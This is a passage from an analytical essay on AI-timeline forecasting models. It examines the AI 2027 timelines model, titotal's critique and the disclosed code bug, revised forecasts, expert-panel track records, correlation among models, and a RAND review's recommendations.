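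A two-week pause loses about 4 per cent of a year's progress, too little to matter in a long forecast. The circumstances of the pauses matter more than their length. They followed dangerous behaviour by very capable systems, so a model should make pauses more likely when AI is advancing fast. They also stopped only one company's training, not the construction of data centres. Chips that accumulate during a pause allow faster progress afterwards, so a pause in training delays AI by less than its own length. A treaty that limited chip production would have a more lasting effect.

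Public opposition can also slow the supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled because of local resistance in the first three months of 2026, and that developers had cancelled $85 billion worth of projects in three years. The $85 billion is only about half of what the largest cloud companies invested in a single quarter. Governments can also speed up supply, by paying for power stations or treating AI as a military race.

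AI Futures Project makes its forecasts conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down. This works for a few years, but the condition will almost certainly fail over thirty. If each year brings a 10 per cent chance of a major intervention, the chance of at least one is 41 per cent in five years and 96 per cent in thirty. Sarma and colleagues recommend examining how a forecast changes under different policies, which also makes it more useful to a government. To do this, a model needs a policy variable with a start date, a duration and a list of the inputs it affects.

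### A specification

A ten-year model can be small, with distributions for only seven inputs. Kwa found that labour's share of research had only a modest effect on his forecast, so the model can use a single value for that share and a single path for staff numbers. The ranges below draw on estimates in this and earlier sections, but the figures for policy are guesses.

| Input | Distribution for a ten-year model |
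|---|---|
| Growth of chip capacity | 2x to 3.3x a year, most likely 2.5x; 1.25x to 2x after the break |
| Date of the break | the a/(a + t) rule, but no later than 2033 |
| Present growth of software efficiency | 3x to 10x a year, most likely 5x |
| Difficulty of finding ideas, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Share of AI research tasks that AI can do now | 25% to 60% |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2, and up to twice as high once AI does 90% of tasks |
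| Policy | each year, a 5% to 20% chance of a delay of three months to three years |

The simulation should sample low chip growth together with an early break, and high past software growth together with low past compute growth. It should also raise the chance of a policy delay as automation advances.

For thirty years, the same model needs these additions:

- **An economy.** The model must calculate spending on chips from world output and the share of it that investors will commit to AI. Output must in turn depend on what AI can do, including physical work.
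- **Chip factories and power stations.** Both take years to build, and AI may eventually shorten that time.
- **Research without people.** Many simulations will reach full automation well before the end, so Kwa's curve, which never gets there, won't do. The model needs a distribution for the returns to research on both sides of 1.
- **Limits.** Published guesses for software range from 4 to 16 orders of magnitude. For the price of computation, Cotra's limit of a millionfold fall is a possible starting point.
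- **Data.** A separate variable should slow the automation of work that nobody has recorded.
- **Repeated breaks.** Each trend may change several times, in either direction.
- **Lasting policies.** Besides short delays, the model needs periods of years in which governments restrict chips or subsidise them.

Nobody has good data for most of these additions, but leaving them out would mean assuming they have no effect. The longer model will therefore give a very wide range of dates. Genewein and colleagues warn that with growth this fast, a median may be of little use to a decision-maker. For the 2040s and 2050s, modellers should instead report how often AI progress stalls, continues steadily or accelerates in each decade, and which inputs account for the differences.

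## How the models have been checked and how they have scored

Each variable added to a model can introduce error, and nobody can score a forecast for the 2040s yet. Modellers and their critics therefore have to use checks that give results sooner, each of which catches some kinds of mistake and misses others.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | Bugs, and differences between a program and its description | Correct code for a wrong theory |
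| Varying the inputs | Which guesses decide the result | Anything the modeller held fixed |
| Outside review | Assumptions the modellers didn't notice making | The true value of an input that nobody has measured |
| Running the model on past data | Equations that can't reproduce what happened | Effects that used to be too small to see |
| Scoring against events | Forecasts that are already wrong | Forecasts that are right for the wrong reasons |
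| Comparing models | Results that depend on one modeller's choices | Errors that the models share |

### The AI 2027 timelines model

The best-documented checks are of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. AI Futures Project published the story in April 2025, and almost a million people visited its website within weeks. None of the story's authors gave 2027 as their median date for superintelligence, but they argued that 2027 was plausible.

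In support of that date, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) predicted in *Timelines Forecast* when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder". With 5 per cent of its computing power, the company could run 30 of these AIs per human engineer, each working 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

Their simpler method extrapolates METR's time horizons at 80 per cent reliability. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 15 minutes, which first doubles in 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. They gave a 40 to 45 per cent chance that each doubling would take 10 per cent less time than the one before, and an equal or slightly higher chance that every doubling would take the same time. They then added a few months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and shortened the whole timeline to allow for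 AI's help with research.

The other method starts when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, METR's set of day-long research tasks. It then adds time for each difficulty those tasks leave out, such as very large programs or work without automatic feedback. Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch also supplied inputs.

| Median year for a superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
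|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon method | 2027 | 2027 | – |
| RE-Bench method | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgement | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

### A curve that ignores its starting point

A computational physicist who writes as titotal read the code and published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The main target was the curve with shrinking doublings. If the first doubling takes T months and each takes 10 per cent less time than the last, then n doublings take:

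T × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9^n approaches zero, so the total never exceeds 10 × T. With T at 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, at the end of 2028. This date doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the horizon a superhuman coder needs.

The table applies the formula to Lifland's ten-year requirement, taken as 20,000 working hours. It leaves out AI's help with research.

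| Horizon in March 2025 | Doublings needed | Months, if each doubling is 10% shorter | Months, if every doubling takes 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 | 37 | 73 |
| 1 second | 26 | 42 | 117 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52 | 45 | 234 |

An AI that could only do 15-nanosecond tasks would be useless, yet on the curve it would replace a company's programmers in less than four years. When a Reddit user tried this starting value in the full simulation, the most likely date was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035, presumably because more than half of the runs use other curves.

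The model started the shrinking at the wrong point. Lifland expects shrinking because very long tasks need few skills that slightly shorter ones don't. That reason depends on task length, but the model counted doublings from March 2025. In May 2025, Lifland updated the model so that, in most simulations, the shrinking began only once the horizon had passed a certain length. titotal found this even stranger, and Lifland replied that the argument is much stronger for long tasks. The update answers the objection about nanoseconds, but the length at which shrinking begins is another guess.

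A further objection is harder to answer. On the original curve, the horizon grows from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks, even without any help from AI. titotal asked what could cause such a jump when a company's chips, data and staff would hardly change in that time.

### Running the model backwards

METR's series then had only 11 data points. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three parameters, and both fitted about equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Checking a curve against so little data can therefore expose a mistake, but it can't justify choosing that particular curve.

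titotal found a bad fit by running the simulation backwards from 2025. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was about two thirds faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30 per cent.

The likely cause was a bug that Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed in December 2025. Suppose AI makes research 1.1 times as fast today, and a superhuman coder will make it 8.5 times as fast. The authors meant the extra speed to grow exponentially from 0.1 to 7.5. Their code instead made the whole speed-up grow exponentially from 1.1 to 8.5. Extending their example gives:

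| Position on the path to a superhuman coder | Intended speed-up | Speed-up in the code |
|---|---|---|
| In the past, a quarter of the path's length before today | 1.03x | 0.66x |
| Today | 1.1x | 1.1x |
| A quarter of the way | 1.3x | 1.8x |
| Halfway | 1.9x | 3.1x |
| Three quarters of the way | 3.5x | 5.1x |
| Superhuman coder | 8.5x | 8.5x |

A speed-up below 1 would mean that AI tools once slowed research down, which nobody believed. titotal had noticed the figure falling below 1 and blamed a badly chosen equation, but the intended formula can't give a value below 1, however far back the simulation goes. The bug also exaggerated AI's help at every later stage and made the median date about nine months too early.

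### What the code left out

The write-up fitted an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores and predicted that AI would match the best people in 2026. titotal read the program and found that the simulation never used this curve. It instead used ranges for the date that Lifland and Jurkovic had entered themselves, and Lifland's ran to January 2031. titotal at first called the omission a falsehood, but withdrew the charge after finding the ranges in one of the write-up's tables.

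The write-up also reported that the RE-Bench curve's upper limit made little difference, but the authors had only tried limits around 2, all well above the target score of 1.5. With a limit of 1.4, AI would never have reached the target. Testing an input over too narrow a range can hide how much it matters, and so can fixing it at one value. The original model shortened each doubling by exactly 10 per cent in every accelerating run, so the published ranges left out the uncertainty about one of the most influential numbers. Kwa varied all his uncertain inputs, but he too kept one shape for the automation curve.

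A widely shared graph labelled as AI 2027's prediction did not come from the model. Lifland compared it with simulations that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, as in the AI 2027 story, and agreed that the graph did not represent them.

### The authors' reply

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied beneath titotal's critique and paid a $500 bounty for the errors it identified. They dropped one argument for acceleration, that companies now release AI sooner after training it, because titotal had shown that it supported the opposite conclusion. They conceded that the model might be better without RE-Bench. At first they said the critique would not change their median much, but Lifland later revised this to say it plausibly would.

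Lifland and Kokotajlo did not concede titotal's central point, that a model needs a strong theoretical basis or a record of matching data before anyone relies on it. They answered that no model could meet this standard and still include everything important, and that theirs was the "least bad" available. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the dispute to how closely a model should match past data, and finds that titotal sometimes asks for too much. That seems right about small differences between graphs, but it is less convincing about the backward run, where the mismatch came from a real error.

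*The practical value of flawed models* is by another outside reader who had already been through the code. That reader doubted that each doubling would take less time than the last, and set the probability of this to about zero, but missed many of the other problems. A single outside reading, even by someone suspicious, therefore does little to guarantee that a model is sound.

A commenter on the exchange complained that if forecasters choose both the curve and its inputs by intuition, they might as well draw the graph by hand. Lifland admitted that he had probably tuned the inputs somewhat towards his existing beliefs. But he and Kokotajlo had both changed their forecast dates because of the modelling, which is some evidence that its results didn't only reflect the opinions they already held.

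### A five-year revision

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model with the AI Futures Model and explained the difference between the two. With Lifland's median inputs and each doubling taking less time than the last, the old model had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new one predicted December 2031.

| Change | Approximate delay | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Updated inputs | 1 year | Slower growth in time horizons |
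| Less help from AI before it can do all coding | 2 years | Ideas get harder to find; smaller speed-ups along the way, partly because of the bug |
| Slower growth of computing power and staff | 1 year | A new projection for the leading company |
| Experiment compute | 1 year | The old model counted only labour |

The project attributes only 0.6 of these years to time horizons growing more slowly than the old model predicted. Most of the rest came from revising the equations. The project could have made many of these revisions in April 2025, because economists have modelled ideas getting harder to find since the 1990s.

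The old model's uncertainty range held up better than its median. Lifland's time horizon method gave an 80 per cent range of 2025 to 2039, which easily includes the revised date. His overall judgement of 2030 was also much closer to the revised date than the model's 2027. He had moved his forecast later partly to allow for unknown mistakes, and he says he is glad he did.

The forecast dates moved earlier again during 2026, and by November the forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher was 2027. If one arrives that year, the model of April 2025 will look accurate even though it had a bug and left out limits on research, so a single correct date would be weak evidence that its equations were right.

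### Scoring AI 2027 against events

AI Futures Project has also graded the scenario by comparing its pace with that of real progress. It first estimated real progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. In August 2026 it gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent, depending on the measures included and how they are averaged. At 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, AI would take over coding in mid-2027, and at 60 per cent, in early 2028.

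The project judged the story's account of coding automation in early 2026 close to what happened. The account of mid-2026 was less accurate. In the story, China's government merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes computing power, but no sign of this had appeared by August. The largest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI.

This is a respectable score for such a detailed scenario, but its authors graded it themselves. Between the two gradings they removed some older predictions and began to estimate AI's help with research separately for public and internal systems, so faster progress may not explain all of the rise from 65 per cent. They also now think that AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than they had assumed in the scenario. A more basic limitation is that most of the scenario's acceleration comes in 2027. A scenario with steady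 growth would have looked much the same until then, so a good score for 2025 and 2026 is weak evidence for the later predictions.

METR's measurements allow a check that doesn't depend on the authors' grading. The table starts each curve at 15 minutes in March 2025 and runs it for 14 months. The first three results are simple calculations, and the fourth comes from titotal's plot of the original model.

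| Curve | Horizon at 80% reliability in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months, METR's original long-run trend | 1 hour |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| First doubling 4.5 months, each one 10% shorter | 2 hours 55 minutes |
| The same, with AI's help and Jurkovic's inputs | About six weeks of work, by mid-2026 |
| METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview | 3 hours 6 minutes |

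The curve that titotal criticised most came closest. The full version, which adds AI's help, was wrong by a factor of about 80, and the bug was in that added part. The result doesn't confirm that doubling times shrink, because a constant doubling time of four months would have given 2 hours 50 minutes. METR also revised its tasks in January 2026, which raised its estimates for some newer systems.

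### Older forecasts and their inputs

Forecasters can also check a model's inputs against events, even when the outcome it predicts is decades away. Cotra's Biological Anchors, the oldest of the detailed models, sets out its assumptions year by year, and Sarma and colleagues conclude that progress has exceeded them. The comparison below uses growth rates from earlier sections.

| Input | Cotra's assumption | Estimate from events |
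|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training run, 2020 to 2025 | 5.3x a year | 5x a year |
| The same, after 2025 | 1.9x a year | No sign of so sharp a slowdown |
| Better algorithms | 1.3x to 1.4x a year | 3x to 10x a year |

Her forecast for compute was very accurate up to 2025. She expected spending to double only every two years after that, but Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on compute was still rising fourfold a year in late 2026. Her large error was in how fast algorithms would improve. Six years of progress at her rates reduces the computation needed by a factor of 4 to 8, but if algorithms improve threefold a year, the factor is about 700.

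How much this matters depends on whether algorithmic progress has a limit, which nobody has tested. In the simplified version of her model given earlier, somebody can afford the required training run in 2048. If algorithms improve 3x a year but still stop after a thousandfold gain, as she assumed for her medium-horizon anchor, the date doesn't move, because progress reaches the limit before 2048 either way, in 2026 instead of 2040. If there is no limit, the date moves to 2033.

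Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 rerun of Davidson's Full Takeoff Model that moved the predicted date of full automation from about 2040 to about 2030. The rerun used Epoch AI's measurements to raise the growth of effective compute from about 2.5x to 12x a year. It also assumed that the AI of late 2024 could already do 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks, which cut the computation needed for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

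| Version | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |
| Both, averaged over scenarios that range from 2026 to 2035 | 2030 |

Only the faster growth was measured. The 2.5 per cent was a judgement within a range of 1 to 10 per cent. Turning it into a requirement for full automation also relies on Davidson's estimate of the gap between slight and complete automation, which was based on analogies. The rerun therefore tests the old inputs but not the equations.

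In the rerun's central scenario, AI does at least 10 per cent of research tasks by the end of 2025 and at least 20 per cent a year later. Kwa later estimated the share at 25 to 50 per cent for January 2026, which would put automation ahead of the scenario. But his estimate is also an educated guess, and the two forecasters may have counted tasks differently.

### The record of expert panels

Experts and superforecasters have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly on benchmarks than it did. In a 2022 tournament, they gave low odds to AI results that later happened. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in September 2025 that both groups had underestimated progress on three tests, which covered competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects, and questions about long texts.

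AI also beat a forecast by the expert panel that the institute surveyed in November and December 2025. The institute asked how well the best AI would do on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent shortly after the survey closed, five years early.

That failure is less dramatic than it sounds because, as a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier systems had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. An AI that could solve 14 per cent of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty, so luck could explain part of the result. Luck is a poor explanation for the whole pattern, though, because the panels' forecasts had been too low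 on other tests as well.

Moving every expert forecast earlier would not reliably correct for this. Scores on tests that resolve within a few years are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts of AGI or economic growth will be, and panels have no record on those questions. Some past forecasts of human-level AI have also been much too early. According to AI Futures Project, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that it would arrive by 2010, then in 1999 revised the date to 2040. The project still thinks that forecasts based on computing power have done surprisingly well, because Moravec and others came closer than most of their contemporaries probably would have. That assessment is generous, since human-level AI hasn't arrived yet.

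Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 dated predictions about AI, in which experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had failed. The results of large surveys of AI researchers are also unstable. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Unless very strong evidence emerged in that year, the respondents cannot have had good reasons for both dates.

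### Why past data say so little about automation

Roodman could test his model of economic growth by fitting it to data from early centuries and comparing its predictions with what happened later. Researchers can't use this method to test the most important feedback in models of AI research, in which better AI speeds up the research, because AI did very little of that research until about 2025.

Kwa's equations imply that the signal would have been faint. With values from the middle of his ranges, effective labour has an exponent of 0.21, so automating a share f of research multiplies output by (1/(1 − f))^0.21.

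| Share of research tasks automated | Gain in research output |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2% |
| 25% | 6% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 90% | 62% |
| 99% | 160% |

Estimates of software progress run from 3x to 10x a year, so a gain of 2 or even 6 per cent would be too small to detect. Two models could match the record up to 2024 equally well even if one has AI's help growing rapidly after 50 per cent automation and the other has it levelling off. Past data can test a model's assumptions about chips, spending and algorithms, and can expose a formula with absurd implications, such as that AI tools used to slow research down, but they can't show how strong the feedback will become.

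Data from 2025 onwards should be more informative, but there is no good series yet. In December 2025 Kokotajlo, writing for AI Futures Project, said he would prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, but nobody had run a high-quality study of it every six months for the past few years. He also worried that METR would have all but given up on measuring time horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost far more to build and to test on people. The measurements might then stop just when steady and accelerating curves begin to diverge.

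### When models agree

Several models now put full automation in the late 2020s or the 2030s, but some of them share inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The Full Takeoff Model and GATE both take the computation needed for AGI from Biological Anchors. According to AI Futures Project, GATE's median inputs give AGI in 2034, and an updated Full Takeoff Model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. If the brain is a bad guide to how much computation AGI needs, both dates are wrong for the same reason. Kwa's model is a simplified AI Futures Model and borrows some of its inputs from other models, so its similar date is only partly independent evidence.

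A second forecast adds much less information when it shares inputs with the first. For example, averaging three forecasts that each have a typical error of three years reduces the typical error to 1.7 years if their errors are independent, but only to 2.8 years if the errors have a correlation of 0.8.

The three anchors Kokotajlo uses to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive share this weakness. The grading of AI 2027 gave a similar date and is more useful because it compares predictions with events, but the same small group also wrote the scenario and graded it.

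Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors. They still treat the general move towards earlier dates as a strong signal, because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models. But the people behind all three read the same news and often one another's work, so the move is some evidence that AI has progressed faster than people expected and much weaker evidence for any particular date.

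### What the RAND review finds missing

In a review published by RAND in April 2026, Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasting with weather forecasting and macroeconomics, where rival groups build competing models, rerun one another's work and learn from frequent outcomes. They find few independent models of AI timelines and no systematic attempt to replicate either Biological Anchors or Davidson's model. Nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI, since it hasn't happened. Outsiders also lack up-to-date information about the most capable systems, and the benchmarks they rely on quickly become less useful as AI approaches full marks or developers train for the test.

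Because of these gaps, the review rates signals by how robust they are. It rates trends in computing power and investment as high, the continuation of scaling laws as medium, and specific dates and forecasts of economic impact as low. It recommends that funders pay institutions independent of AI companies to run adversarial tests of influential models and regularly compare the models' predictions with events. It also asks AI companies to measure, in a standard way, the share of their research done by AI. That measurement would help the models in this field most, because it is the input that past data can't supply.

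The recommendations are sensible, but the call for independence is slightly at odds with how the text was written. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of it, and RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised their work.

Individuals have done some of the replication that the review says is lacking. One person reran Davidson's model, Halperin reran Kwa's, and titotal criticized in detail the timelines model behind AI 2027. None of this was systematic. For example, titotal worked in spare time and covered only one of the scenario's five technical appendices. Even so, the model's authors corrected several errors in response, which cost them $500.
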